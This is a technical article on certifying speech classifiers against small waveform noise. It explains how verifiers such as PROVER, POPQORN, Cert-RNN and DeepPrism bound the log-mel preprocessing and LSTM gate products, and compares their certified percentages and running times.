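Ryou and colleagues' paper describes the two lines bounding the logarithm as parallel, but its formula for the upper line is the tangent at the midpoint, whose slope differs from the chord's. This error doesn't affect the certificates, because any tangent to the logarithm lies above the curve and is therefore a sound upper bound. The description would be correct for the square, where the tangent at the midpoint has the same slope as the chord.

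A tangent truly parallel to the chord would touch the logarithm at about 6.17 instead of 6.5, and the gap between the two lines would be 0.081 everywhere. This lowers the largest gap from 0.101 but raises the average slightly, from 0.0800 to 0.0815. For any curve that bends downwards, the midpoint tangent encloses the least area of all tangents, so the published formula is reasonable as well as sound.

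Substituting the bounds for the square into the bounds for the logarithm gives bounds on the feature in terms of the original *x*:

*0.811x − 0.276 ≤ ln(x²) ≤ 0.769x − 0.051.*

These lines are 0.14 apart at *x = 2* and 0.10 apart at *x = 3*. The gaps from the two stages have added up, but the bounds on the feature still depend on *x*. One more substitution, through *M₁*, expresses the bounds in terms of the waveform samples. The same procedure, called back-substitution, later carries bounds through the network's layers.

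### Bands that may hold no energy

Everything so far assumes that the energy in a band stays above zero, which can fail in quiet passages. If the interval for a real or imaginary part runs from a negative number to a positive one, its square can be zero, so the square has no positive lower bound. The best non-negative lower line is then zero, and the logarithm has no lower limit as its argument approaches zero.

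Each band adds up the squared real and imaginary parts of several bins, so its lower bound is zero only if the intervals for both parts of every bin in the band include zero. If at least one bin is certain to hold some energy, the lower bound on the logarithm stays finite.

In a 400-sample frame with a Hamming window, the absolute weights for the real or imaginary part of a typical bin add up to about 138, so noise in the box can move that part by up to 138ε. Steady background hiss with an RMS value of *s* gives the same part a typical size of only about 8.9*s*, because the contributions of random samples mostly cancel, while those of the worst-case noise all add. Pre-emphasis scales both figures by nearly the same factor. The interval for a typical part therefore reaches zero once ε exceeds roughly one fifteenth of *s*, so noise about 24 dB below the hiss can cancel that part completely.

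For a 16-bit recording that peaks at full scale, ε is 3.3 steps at −80 dB, so the problem begins where the background has an RMS of about 50 steps. That is 56 dB below the peak, a plausible level for a pause in a clean recording. At −90 dB, the problem begins at an RMS of about 16 steps.

Narrow bands are the most likely to have a lower bound of zero on their energy. At the noise level just described, the interval for any one real or imaginary part includes zero about two thirds of the time. A band of two bins has four such parts, and if they were independent, all four intervals would include zero in about one frame in five. In a band of 25 bins, this would practically never happen. The narrowest bands are also the lowest in frequency, below about 100 Hz, where many voices have little energy.

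Loose bounds only partly explain the failure. When noise can actually cancel nearly all the energy in a band, the true feature drops steeply. Reducing the energy by a factor of a million lowers its natural logarithm by 13.8, even if the energy was already inaudible. An inaudible change in the audio can therefore greatly change the output of a network that uses these features.

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so digital silence is a problem even without an attack. Feature-extraction programs therefore commonly set a floor, either by adding a small constant to the energy or by replacing any smaller value with that constant. Adding a constant is easy for a verifier to handle because it only shifts the range over which the logarithm needs bounds. Replacing small values puts a kink in the curve, which needs its own pair of bounding lines.

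A floor makes the lower bound finite but not necessarily useful. Suppose the energy in a band ranges from 0 to 9 and the program adds 0.000001 before taking the logarithm. The chord then starts at −13.8 and has risen only to −12 at an energy of 1, where the true value is 0. If the program adds 0.01 instead, the chord is at about −3.8 at the same point. A higher floor makes proofs easier and the features less sensitive, but it removes detail from quiet sounds.

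The threshold δ inside the verifier cannot replace a floor in the preprocessing. If the energy can be zero, a verifier that assumed it was at least 0.00001 would ignore some of the recordings in the box and could issue a false certificate. A lower limit is sound only if the program that feeds the network applies the same limit. Anyone reusing PROVER should therefore compare the verifier's code with their preprocessing code. Ryou and colleagues published their code in April 2021 as a 2.4 GB virtual machine with instructions for running it, and the preprocessing code there determines which features their certificates describe.

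The closely trimmed spoken digits are easier to verify in this respect than clips from Speech Commands, which have more background around the word and therefore more quiet frames.

### How much the linear bounds gain

Ryou and colleagues measured the value of their preprocessing bounds by replacing them with plain intervals and certifying spoken digits again. The certified fraction, counted among correctly classified recordings, fell at both noise levels:

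| Relative level *D* | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dB | 86% | 61% |
| −80 dB | 70% | 20% |

Intervals certify 25 fewer of the 100 test recordings at −90 dB and 50 fewer at −80 dB. Both columns use the same network, so the extra certificates come entirely from tracking the bounds more precisely.

The formulas for the square help explain why intervals do so much worse at the higher noise level. If a part has the clean value *a* and can move by *r* in either direction without reaching zero, the interval for its square has a width of *4·|a|·r*, while the gap between the two lines is only *r²*. For a part 100 times as large as *r*, the interval is 400 times as wide as the gap. Raising the noise by 10 dB multiplies *r* by about 3.2. This makes the interval 3.2 times as wide and the gap ten times as large, but the interval is still 126 times as wide as the gap. At −90 dB, the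 intervals are still narrow enough for many recordings, because the correct label scores well above the others. At −80 dB, the intervals are too wide for the margins of most recordings.

Besides the width of each interval, the verifier loses precision because intervals ignore how features depend on each other. It has to allow for noise that raises a band in one frame and lowers it in the next, even where the two frames share most of their samples. The experiment changes the bounds on the square and the logarithm at the same time, so it does not show how much each contributes. It also covers only one small dataset, and the gain could differ for longer clips or for networks that rely on other features.

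An earlier manuscript by the same group, "Certifying Neural Network Audio Classifiers", claims 95% more certified inputs than intervals at −90 dB. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 20 to 39 recordings out of 100, or from 40 to 78. In the same terms, the results for spoken digits are increases of 41% at −90 dB and 250% at −80 dB. The later experiment is easier to interpret because it gives both fractions and changes only the preprocessing.

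### Starting from the features instead

A verifier could avoid most of this work by starting the proof at the network's input, with an interval around each log-mel value, but the resulting box of features would not correspond to a set of recordings. Many combinations of values in the box could not come from any waveform, because overlapping frames are computed from some of the same samples. The proof also covers a given noise in the waveform only if the features of the altered recording fall inside the box, and checking this requires the bounds derived above.

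Certifying a model against noise in the features instead of the waveform can make results look better than they are. Park and colleagues, who use randomised smoothing, certified 68.42% of environmental sounds when they added the random noise to log-mel features and 65.53% when they added it to the waveform. They point out that the higher figure is a guarantee about features rather than waveforms.

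For some disturbances, though, the features are the natural place to start. Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, study the kind of changes that a different microphone or room might cause. They multiply each mel band by its own factor between *1 − ε* and *1 + ε*, fixed for the whole recording. (Here ε limits the factors, not the sample values.) An attacker can choose only 64 or 128 numbers, depending on the network, instead of one for every sample. The factors they found still greatly reduced the accuracy of two widely used audio networks on speech commands, environmental sounds and musical notes.

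Dettmer and colleagues leave proofs against such filters to future work. The preprocessing should be the easy part of such a proof. If the network takes logarithms after the filter, multiplying a band by *h* adds *ln h* to that band's feature in every frame. The features are then exact linear functions of a few unknown shifts, so the verifier needs no new bounds for the square or the logarithm.

The problem of empty bands returns only in the extreme case, ε = 1, where a factor can be zero. A zero factor silences the band and sends its logarithm to minus infinity unless the program has a floor. This case also tests the attacks, because setting every factor to zero is already known to destroy all the information in a recording. Neither the gradient-based search nor random search found that filter reliably.

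## Carrying the bounds through the recurrent network

After the preprocessing, the verifier has a lower and an upper linear bound on every log-mel feature and must carry these bounds through the network to the label scores. In the speech classifiers that Ryou and colleagues certify, the features of each frame pass through one layer of piecewise-linear units and then two long short-term memory (LSTM) layers. An LSTM processes the frames in order and carries a state from each frame to the next. Its update rule multiplies changing quantities together, and these products are the main obstacle to a proof.

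### What an LSTM computes

An LSTM layer keeps two lists of numbers between frames: the cell state *c*, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state *h*, which is its output. At frame *t* it receives a list of inputs *z_t* and computes four weighted sums of these inputs and the previous hidden state:

*f = W_f·[z_t, h_(t−1)] + b_f*

*i = W_i·[z_t, h_(t−1)] + b_i*

*g = W_g·[z_t, h_(t−1)] + b_g*

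*o = W_o·[z_t, h_(t−1)] + b_o*

Training fixes the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*. The layer then updates its two states, multiplying the lists entry by entry:

*c_t = σ(f)·c_(t−1) + σ(i)·tanh(g)*

*h_t = σ(o)·tanh(c_t)*

The sigmoid function, *σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^(−v))*, rises from 0 to 1, and tanh rises from −1 to 1. Each sigmoid acts as a gate:

- The forget gate, σ(f), sets how much of the old memory survives. Near 1 it keeps the memory, and near 0 it erases it.
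- The candidate, tanh(g), is the new content, and the input gate, σ(i), sets how much of it enters the memory.
- The output gate, σ(o), sets how much of the memory appears in the output.

The hidden state of the first layer is the input to the second. After the last frame, further weighted sums turn the hidden state into label scores.

A verifier treats this loop as one long chain with a copy of the layer for every frame. The weighted sums lose no precision, as in the preprocessing, but three products do for each entry of the state in each frame: σ(f)·c, σ(i)·tanh(g) and σ(o)·tanh(c). Ryou and colleagues' network for spoken digits has two layers of 32 entries and reads about 15 frames per recording, so a single proof involves roughly 2,800 of these products.

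### Back-substitution

PROVER builds on DeepPoly, a method that Singh, Vechev and others published in 2019 for networks without recurrence. For every quantity in the network, DeepPoly stores the smallest and largest values it might take, as an interval. It also stores a pair of linear bounds on the quantity, written in terms of quantities computed earlier.

Suppose the verifier wants a lower bound on *2p − 3q*, where *p* and *q* are outputs of some layer. It replaces *p* with its lower linear bound, because a smaller *p* makes the expression smaller. It replaces *q* with its upper linear bound, because *q* has a negative coefficient and a larger *q* makes the expression smaller. The result is a linear expression in the quantities of the layer before. The verifier collects the terms, looks at the new signs and substitutes again, until the expression contains only waveform samples:

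*a_1·x_1 + … + a_T·x_T + b.*

As with the weighted sums in the preprocessing, the minimum over the perturbation region is the value on the clean recording minus *ε·Σ|a_j|*. A certificate starts from the true label's score minus another label's score and requires this minimum to be positive.

Collecting terms at each step keeps the cancellations between *p* and *q* that separate ranges would miss, just as it did in the preprocessing.

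PROVER also runs a back-substitution for the inputs of every product, because it needs the range of a curved function's inputs to enclose that function tightly. For a product in frame 10, the back-substitution passes through all ten frames, so the total work grows roughly with the square of the number of frames.

### Why the products are hard

The curves in the preprocessing, the square and the logarithm, each bend in one direction only, so a tangent always stays on one side of the curve. The gate products depend on two variables and are surfaces rather than curves. PROVER needs a plane below each surface and a plane above it:

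*A·x + B·y + C ≤ σ(x)·tanh(y)* for the lower plane, and the reverse for the upper.

Here *x* and *y* are the two inputs of one product, such as *o* and *c*. Each lies in a known interval, so the pair (*x*, *y*) lies in a rectangle.

A tangent plane is not a valid bound in general. For example, the simpler product σ(x)·y has the tangent plane *y/2* at *x = y = 0*. The surface minus this plane is *(σ(x) − ½)·y*, which is positive when *x* and *y* have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. The surface is saddle-shaped there, so the plane cuts through it and bounds it on neither side.

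The best lower plane stays below the surface at every point of the rectangle and leaves the least volume between the two. Ryou and colleagues note that this problem has no closed-form solution, unlike the corresponding problem for a sigmoid or tanh alone. It has three unknowns, *A*, *B* and *C*, but infinitely many constraints, one for every point of the rectangle.

### Fitting a plane and shifting it

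PROVER solves an approximate version first and then corrects it. It draws 100 random points *(x_k, y_k)* from the rectangle and looks for the plane that minimizes

*Σ [σ(x_k)·tanh(y_k) − (A·x_k + B·y_k + C)]*

while staying at or below the surface at those 100 points. The sigmoids and tanhs in this sum are now known numbers. Both the sum and the constraints are linear in *A*, *B* and *C*, which makes this a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly and quickly.

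The plane may still poke through the surface between the sampled points, and a verifier that used it as it stands could issue false certificates. PROVER therefore computes the smallest value, over the whole rectangle, of

*E(x, y) = σ(x)·tanh(y) − (A·x + B·y + C)*

and adds this value to *C*. If the plane rises above the surface by at most 0.02, the smallest value of *E* is −0.02, and the shift lowers the plane by exactly that amount. The plane then touches the surface without crossing it. PROVER finds the upper plane in the same way, with the directions reversed.

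The proof is only as good as this minimum, so sampling is not good enough for the second step. PROVER uses a standard fact of calculus: a smooth function on a rectangle reaches its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where its slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Writing *s = σ(x)* and *t = tanh(y)*, the derivatives are

*∂E/∂x = s(1 − s)·t − A*

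*∂E/∂y = s(1 − t²) − B.*

On the left and right edges, *x* is fixed, so *s* is known, and setting the derivative along the edge to zero gives *t² = 1 − B/s*. On the top and bottom edges, *t* is known, and setting the derivative along the edge to zero gives *s(1 − s) = A/t*, a quadratic equation in *s*.

In the interior, both derivatives must be zero at once. The first gives *t = A/(s(1 − s))*. Substituting this into the second gives

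*s − A²/(s(1 − s)²) = B,*

and multiplying by *s(1 − s)²* and rearranging gives

*s(s − B)(1 − s)² = A².*

Expanded, this is the quartic equation in Ryou and colleagues' paper:

*s⁴ − (2 + B)s³ + (1 + 2B)s² − B·s − A² = 0.*

A quartic has at most four real roots. PROVER keeps those that correspond to points in the rectangle. The four corners and up to eight points on the edges bring the total to at most 16 points. The smallest value of *E* at these points is the exact minimum, apart from rounding.

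The other product, σ(x)·y, requires checking even fewer points. The second-derivative test gives *−(s(1 − s))²*, which is always negative, so every interior stationary point is a saddle and the minimum lies on the boundary. On the left and right edges the function is linear in *y*, so only the corners need checking. The top and bottom edges again give a quadratic.

The shift makes any plane sound, so the random points affect only how tight the plane is. An unlucky sample produces a looser bound and perhaps a failed proof, but never a false proof. Ryou and colleagues show that, with high probability, the volume under the surface approaches the smallest possible value as the number of points grows. They build on an earlier method for image classifiers that found the shift by repeatedly dividing the region and searching the parts, which takes much longer.

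### Tuning the planes for one proof

The plane with the smallest volume is the best choice for a single product on its own, but it may not be the best for the proof. Back-substitution ends by evaluating a linear expression at the corner of the perturbation region where the expression is lowest. A plane that is tight near the product's values at that corner can therefore help more than one that is moderately tight everywhere.

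PROVER therefore prepares five candidate planes for each lower bound and five for each upper bound. One of each five is fitted to points sampled across the whole rectangle. Splitting the rectangle along either diagonal gives two triangles, for four in total, and each of the other four planes is fitted to points from one of these triangles. Each candidate is tightest where its points were sampled, but PROVER shifts it until it is valid over the entire rectangle.

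The bound that enters the proof is a weighted average of the five:

*λ_0·P_0 + λ_1·P_1 + λ_2·P_2 + λ_3·P_3 + λ_4·P_4,*

with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. Any such average is sound. At each point of the rectangle, all five lower planes are at or below the surface, and an average of five numbers cannot exceed the largest of them. The same argument holds for upper planes.

Gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks, chooses the weights. The algorithm works as follows:

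1. Pick a wrong label and start from random weights.
2. Run back-substitution with the current weights to get a lower bound on the true label's score minus the wrong label's score.
3. If the bound is positive, this label is finished.
4. Otherwise, compute how the bound responds to a small change in each weight, adjust all the weights in the direction that raises it, and return to step 2.

PROVER runs at most 100 rounds of gradient descent. It certifies the recording only if every wrong label yields a positive bound, and each label can have its own weights. A function called softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, so the weighted average remains valid in every round. Gradient descent may not find the best weights, but any weights that give a positive bound complete the proof for that label.

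Ryou and colleagues use the name PROVER (LP), after the linear program, for the version with a single plane per bound, and PROVER (OPT) for the version with tuned weights.

### A worked example

Ryou and colleagues illustrate both versions on an LSTM layer that takes a single number *x* between −1.2 and 1.2 and has two outputs, *h₁* and *h₂*. There is no earlier frame, so the forget gate has no effect. *i*, *g* and *o* all equal *x* for *h₁* and *0.5x + 1* for *h₂*. The task is to prove that *h₂* always exceeds *h₁*.

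The network is small enough to check directly. The difference *h₂ − h₁* is about 0.18 at *x = −1.2*, 0.37 at *x = 0* and 0.10 at *x = 1.2*, where it is smallest. The claim is therefore true with a margin of about 0.10, so a sufficiently precise verifier should be able to prove it.

With a single plane per bound, PROVER obtains a lower plane for *h₂* and an upper plane for *h₁*:

*h₂ ≥ 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01*

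*h₁ ≤ −0.09·o₁ + 0.66·c₁ + 0.14*

In the difference, *c₂* has a positive coefficient and *c₁* a negative one, so the next substitution needs a lower plane for *c₂* and an upper plane for *c₁*:

*c₂ ≥ 0.07·i₂ + 0.27·g₂ + 0.09*

*c₁ ≤ −0.04·i₁ + 0.38·g₁ + 0.25*

Every remaining quantity is either *x* or *0.5x + 1*. Collecting the terms gives

*h₂ − h₁ ≥ 0.196·(0.5x + 1) − 0.134x − 0.254 = −0.036x − 0.057.*

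The right-hand side is lowest at *x = 1.2*, where it is about −0.10. The paper gives −0.11, a difference that rounding in the published coefficients can explain. Either way the bound is negative, so it proves nothing.

Most of the loss comes from the lower bound on *h₂*. At *x = 1.2*, this bound is 0.37, while the true value of *h₂* is 0.54. The upper bound on *h₁* is 0.47, close to its true value of 0.43.

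For *h₂*, the five candidates include only two different planes. The table shows the values of both planes, and of the average that PROVER uses, at the true *o₂* and *c₂* for each end of the input range.

| | *x* = −1.2 | *x* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| True value of *h₂* | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 0.04·o₂ + 0.46·c₂ + 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| 0.13·o₂ + 0.63·c₂ − 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Tuned average | 0.06 | 0.49 |

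The first plane has the smaller volume and is almost exact at the lower end, where the proof has more margin than it needs. The second is much tighter at the upper end, where the margin is smallest. Gradient descent gives the second plane 69% of the weight, which produces the bound *h₂ ≥ 0.10·o₂ + 0.58·c₂ − 0.11*.

This change alone would raise the bound on the difference only to about −0.08, because the lowest point then moves to *x = −1.2*, where the upper plane for *h₁* is loose. PROVER also tunes the planes for the other products, which raises the bound to 0.01. That is far below the true margin of 0.10, but it is positive, which completes the proof.

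The paper's example contains two misprints. The constant in the last line of the derivation is printed as −0.10 but should be about −0.25. With the printed value, the first attempt would already have succeeded. The paper also gives the range of *c₂* as −0.79 to 0.62, but *c₂* reaches 0.77 at *x = 1.2*. This second error is only in the printed interval and does not undermine the example, because both lower planes for *h₂* are valid over the true range of *c₂*.

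### POPQORN

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) presented *POPQORN* as the first verifier to give guarantees for LSTMs. It also encloses each gate product between two planes and substitutes backwards from the output to the input, with the same rule for signs. Besides LSTMs, it handles plain recurrent networks and gated recurrent units, a simpler relative of the LSTM.

In POPQORN, Ko and colleagues find each plane by solving a separate constrained optimization problem with gradient descent. This requires an iterative search for both planes of every product, which adds up to thousands of searches for a network the size of the spoken-digit classifier. PROVER instead solves a small linear program and uses gradient descent only for the final score difference, where it improves all the planes together. Ryou and colleagues add that POPQORN's search is not guaranteed to find the best plane.

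POPQORN and PROVER also differ in the last step. POPQORN, as published, computes a lower bound on the true label's score and an upper bound on each other score, and certifies the input if the lower bound is at least as large as every upper bound. PROVER directly bounds the difference between the true label's score and each other score. In the worked example, *h₂* ranges from 0.13 to 0.54 and *h₁* from −0.07 to 0.43. These ranges overlap, so comparing separate bounds would fail to certify the input even if the bounds were exact, although *h₂* is larger than *h₁* for every *x*.

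Ko and colleagues tested their bounds on LSTMs, using images of handwritten digits cut into slices that the network reads as frames. With four frames and 32 hidden units, the smallest successful attack they found was on average about 13 times as large as the certified perturbation. With 14 frames, it was about 32 times as large. The true limit lies between the certified perturbation and the smallest successful attack. Part of the gap may be due to weak attacks, but its growth suggests that the bounds loosen as the sequence gets longer.

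Ryou and colleagues compared the two verifiers on a similar task because POPQORN was too slow for their speech classifiers. The network had one LSTM layer with 32 hidden units and read each image as seven slices. For ten correctly classified images, they perturbed one slice at a time and searched for the largest perturbation that each verifier could certify. Both versions of PROVER certified larger perturbations than POPQORN at every position. The first slice was the hardest for all three, since the error it introduces passes through every later step. It gave these average times per image:

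| Verifier | Seconds per image | Speed relative to POPQORN |
|---|---|---|
| POPQORN | 2,160 | 1 |
| PROVER (OPT) | 348 | 6.21 times as fast |
| PROVER (LP) | 65 | 33.2 times as fast |

Ten images are enough to show a large difference in speed, but the exact ratios depend on how POPQORN is run. Ko and colleagues report that 1,000 images took about four hours with four frames and one day with 14, on a server with 16 graphics processors. If all 16 were busy, that is roughly 4 and 23 processor-minutes per image, compared with the 36 minutes that Ryou and colleagues measured for seven frames on newer hardware. Processing many images at once probably makes POPQORN more efficient than the comparison suggests, though still slow.

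### Cert-RNN

Another verifier from the same year as PROVER's publication avoids iterative searches altogether. Du, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Cert-RNN*, represent the possible values at each stage as a zonotope, a shape described by a centre plus a weighted sum of error terms:

*centre + α_1·e_1 + α_2·e_2 + …*, where each *e* lies between −1 and 1.

This representation also tracks dependencies that separate intervals lose, because two quantities that share an error term vary together. Weighted sums again add no approximation error. Cert-RNN carries the shape forward from input to output, without back-substitution.

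Each non-linear operation adds a new error term. Cert-RNN encloses the operation's surface between two parallel planes, and half the vertical distance between them becomes the weight of the new term. For tanh alone, the bounds are two lines parallel to the chord and tangent to the curve. For σ(x)·tanh(y), Du and colleagues distinguish nine cases according to the ranges of *x* and *y* and derive a formula for each. The product σ(x)·y has three cases. Evaluating a formula is much faster than fitting a plane, but requiring parallel planes excludes pairs that might be tighter, and Cert-RNN does not adjust its planes to the property being proved.

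Du and colleagues also tried a cruder version that bounds the sigmoid and the tanh separately and multiplies the results, which introduces three sources of error instead of one. On their smallest LSTM, this cut the time from 2.66 minutes to 0.90 but lowered the average certified perturbation from 0.0187 to 0.0132. Treating each product as a single surface, as all three verifiers do, is therefore worth the extra time.

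Cert-RNN improved on POPQORN more in speed than in precision. On that smallest LSTM, POPQORN took 46.78 minutes on average, about 18 times as long as Cert-RNN (the paper's text gives 23 times, which doesn't match its own numbers), and Cert-RNN's certified perturbation was 23% larger. On the LSTMs the paper labels as having four or seven layers, Cert-RNN was still 16 to 19 times as fast, but its certified perturbations were only 2% to 5% larger.

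Du and colleagues say Cert-RNN is more precise than POPQORN because POPQORN uses interval arithmetic, which ignores connections between variables. But Ko and colleagues describe POPQORN as carrying linear bounds all the way back to the input. The difference in precision more likely comes from the different planes the two methods use as bounds. Cert-RNN also bounds each score separately before comparing them at the end, although subtracting one zonotope from another would preserve the connections between the scores.

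PROVER and Cert-RNN were each tested against POPQORN, but on different networks and hardware and not against each other, so their speed-ups do not show which is better. Cert-RNN's published tests cover images, text and web addresses but no audio. Using it on speech would require zonotope versions of the bounds for the square and the logarithm.

### The cost of more frames and more layers

Every product adds a gap between its planes, and the cell state carries that gap forwards. As a rough illustration, suppose each frame adds one unit of error to the cell state. If the forget gate stays at 0.5, the accumulated error levels off at two units, but if it stays at 0.9, the error reaches almost eight units after 15 frames. A network that retains more of its cell state therefore accumulates more error in its bounds. In a real LSTM, the error also feeds back into the gates.

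Ryou and colleagues used handwritten digits to measure the effect of size. They perturbed the entire image with ε = 0.01 and tested the first 100 correctly classified images for each network. All the networks below have 32 hidden units per layer.

| Frames | LSTM layers | Certified, LP | Certified, OPT | Seconds, OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
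| 4 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Going from four frames to seven lost far more certificates than tuning could recover. Extra layers hurt the LP version but not the OPT version, and Ryou and colleagues tentatively attribute this to deeper networks having more adjustable weights. The rise from 91% to 95% is too small to show that depth helps, particularly since each row is a separately trained network, but the gap between the two versions clearly widens with depth. It also widens with the perturbation. On the two-layer network with four frames, at ε = 0.013, the LP version certified 39% of images and the OPT version 89%.

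The sensitivity to the number of frames matters for speech because recordings have many of them. A one-second clip with a new frame every 10 ms has about 100 frames, compared with 15 in the spoken-digit tests. Designers can choose longer frames that start further apart, which leaves the verifier fewer frames to process in sequence but captures less detail about how the sound changes.

Width is a smaller problem. With four frames and one layer, the OPT version certified 91% of images with 32 hidden units and 95% with 128, while its running time rose from 14.5 to 52.4 seconds. Ryou and colleagues also ran PROVER on a network with four layers of 256 hidden units that recognises human activities from motion sensors. Certifying this network took less time than certifying the speech classifiers, partly because it has only six labels and so needs five score differences per input.

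### Other kinds of network

Several other verifiers for recurrent networks avoid the gate products because they do not support LSTMs. Among those Ryou and colleagues mention, one encodes the network as a mixed-integer program and requires ReLUs, which are units that output either zero or their input. Another searches for a property that stays true from each time step to the next, and it requires plain recurrent networks without gates.

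*Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a later tool, BPMC2, which also works with ReLU networks. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it maps an input region with flat sides to a collection of output regions with flat sides. BPMC2 follows these regions through the network and replaces them with simpler, larger ones when they acquire too many corners. If it finds an apparent counterexample, it works backwards to check whether a real input could produce it. This approach does not carry over directly to LSTMs, because sigmoids and tanhs turn flat sides into curved ones.

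BPMC2 can, however, express more properties than that the label stays fixed. Liang and colleagues state them in a temporal logic, a formal language for claims about sequences, such as that a condition holds at every step or eventually becomes true. For audio, it could describe how a keyword spotter should behave over a continuous stream. BPMC2 can also use random samples to estimate the share of allowed inputs that satisfy a property, but a high share would not rule out a rare adversarial noise.

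Many audio classifiers use convolutional networks instead of recurrent ones. A convolution computes weighted sums, using the same small set of weights at every position of its input, and DeepPoly handles weighted sums exactly. If ReLUs are the only non-linear units, each needs only a pair of bounding lines in two dimensions. Once the preprocessing has been bounded, such a network should be easier for a PROVER-type verifier to certify than an LSTM of similar depth. The number of frames would also matter less, because no state passes through all of them in turn.

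Attention networks, also called transformers, bring products back. They compare positions in the input by multiplying pairs of changing numbers, *x·y*, and adding up the results. Planes for this product do have simple formulas. If *x* is at least *l_x* and *y* is at least *l_y*, then *(x − l_x)(y − l_y)* cannot be negative, and expanding it gives a lower plane:

*x·y ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.*

The plane is exact along two edges of the rectangle, but at the opposite corner it is too low by the product of the two interval widths, so doubling both widths makes the gap four times as large. Attention then passes the sums through a softmax, which involves exponentials and a division, and multiplies again, and each of these operations needs its own bounds. Ryou and colleagues expect their method to extend easily to transformers, and sampling followed by a shift could in principle fit planes to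 any of these surfaces. But computing the exact shift requires solving for the stationary points, which they did only for the two LSTM products.

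## What has been certified with worst-case bounds

The main worst-case proofs about speech come from two experiments by Ryou and colleagues, one on spoken digits and one on Speech Commands. In both, the perturbation region is a box around the waveform.

### Spoken digits

The digit network has two LSTM layers of 32 units and classifies 83.6% of the test recordings correctly. Ryou and colleagues ran PROVER on the first 100 correctly classified recordings, at relative levels from −90 to −70 dB. It certified 86 of them at −90 dB and 70 at −80 dB.

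Tuning the planes mattered most for the loudest noise. At −70 dB, PROVER with tuned planes certified twice as many recordings as the version with one plane per bound. At −90 dB, one plane per bound was enough to certify most recordings, so tuning could add little.

If the 100 tested recordings are typical, 70% of the correctly classified recordings is about 59% of all recordings. But for a random sample of 100, the 95% interval around 70% is about 60% to 78%. The tested recordings were the first 100, which may not be a random sample if the files are sorted by word or speaker.

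### Speech Commands

The network for Speech Commands is slightly larger, with two LSTM layers of 50 units, and it chooses among 35 words with 80% accuracy. PROVER certified 75% of the correctly classified recordings at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB, or roughly 60% and 37% of all recordings.

PROVER certified similar shares of the two datasets, 70% and 75%, but the noise level for Speech Commands was 30 dB lower than for the digits, which makes the noise about 32 times smaller in amplitude relative to the recording.

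In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both datasets at the same levels, which allows a direct comparison. They ran their own verifier DeepPrism, the single-plane version of PROVER, and RNN-Guard, a 2023 method that uses a variant of zonotopes. The table gives the certified percentages.

| Relative level | Digits: RNN-Guard | Digits: PROVER | Digits: DeepPrism | Commands: RNN-Guard | Commands: PROVER | Commands: DeepPrism |
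|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −100 dB | 51 | 97 | 97 | 20 | 44 | 46 |
| −95 dB | 39 | 90 | 90 | 6 | 28 | 29 |
| −90 dB | 27 | 86 | 88 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| −85 dB | 11 | 81 | 84 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| −80 dB | 0 | 70 | 72 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

PROVER's results for digits at −90 and −80 dB match those Ryou and colleagues published, so Lin and colleagues probably used the same network and the same definition of the noise level. On Speech Commands, the certified share roughly halves with every 5 dB of extra noise. At −80 dB, PROVER certifies 70% of the digits but only 3% of the commands.

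Lin and colleagues also give running times, without a unit but most likely in seconds per recording. Single-plane PROVER took about 22 for a digit and 18 for a command at every noise level, because it always fits the same number of planes. DeepPrism took about 21 and 15. RNN-Guard took between 57 and 112 where it certified anything. On one of the image networks in the same paper, DeepPrism took four to six times as long with tuned planes as with single ones. If that ratio holds for speech, a proof with tuned planes would take one or two minutes for a recording that lasts a second or less.

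### What DeepPrism changes

DeepPrism uses the same back-substitution as PROVER but chooses the planes around each gate product differently. PROVER looks for planes that lie close to the surface. DeepPrism minimizes

*w·H + (1 − w)·V.*

*H* is the vertical distance between the two planes at the centre of the rectangle, and this distance is proportional to the volume between them. *V* adds up how much each plane's height at the four corners differs from its height at the centre, so it is small when the planes are nearly level. Lin and colleagues tried every weight *w* from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and chose 0.674.

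DeepPrism's improvement over PROVER more likely comes from its preference for level planes than from fitting the upper and lower planes together. A level plane has small coefficients, so back-substitution multiplies the errors from earlier steps by smaller numbers. The DeepPrism paper argues instead that PROVER loses precision by fitting the two planes separately. But both *H* and *V* split into one part for the upper plane and one for the lower, and no constraint links the planes, so solving two separate problems would give the same result.

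The improvement is at most three percentage points on speech but much larger on handwritten digits. For a network with four frames and one LSTM layer of 32 units, at ε = 0.012, single-plane PROVER certified 45% of the images and DeepPrism certified 83%. The speech networks differ from this one in several ways, including the number of frames and the preprocessing, and the paper does not isolate which difference limits the improvement.

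### Why proofs fail

Louder noise widens the range of every quantity in the network, and the bounds loosen faster than the noise grows. An experiment on images suggests that loose bounds can account for many of the failed proofs. Lin and colleagues varied how DeepPrism divides the rectangle when it prepares the candidate planes that gradient descent later combines. On a network with four frames and two layers, at ε = 0.020, they obtained these results:

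| Division of the rectangle | Certified | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 triangles, as in PROVER | 20% | 22.1 |
| 4 smaller rectangles | 54% | 21.7 |
| 16 smaller rectangles | 64% | 38.4 |

The network and the noise are the same in all three rows, so at least 44% of the images were safe even though the triangles could not prove it. At this noise level, four rectangles took about as long as four triangles, and at the five lower levels in the same test the rectangles took 8% to 28% longer. Repeating the speech experiments with rectangles would therefore be a fairly quick way to find out whether the published shares understate what those networks can withstand.

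Both DeepPrism and PROVER certify fewer inputs as sequences get longer. On the image networks at ε = 0.012, going from four frames to seven lowered the share certified from 83% to 53% for DeepPrism and from 45% to 14% for single-plane PROVER.

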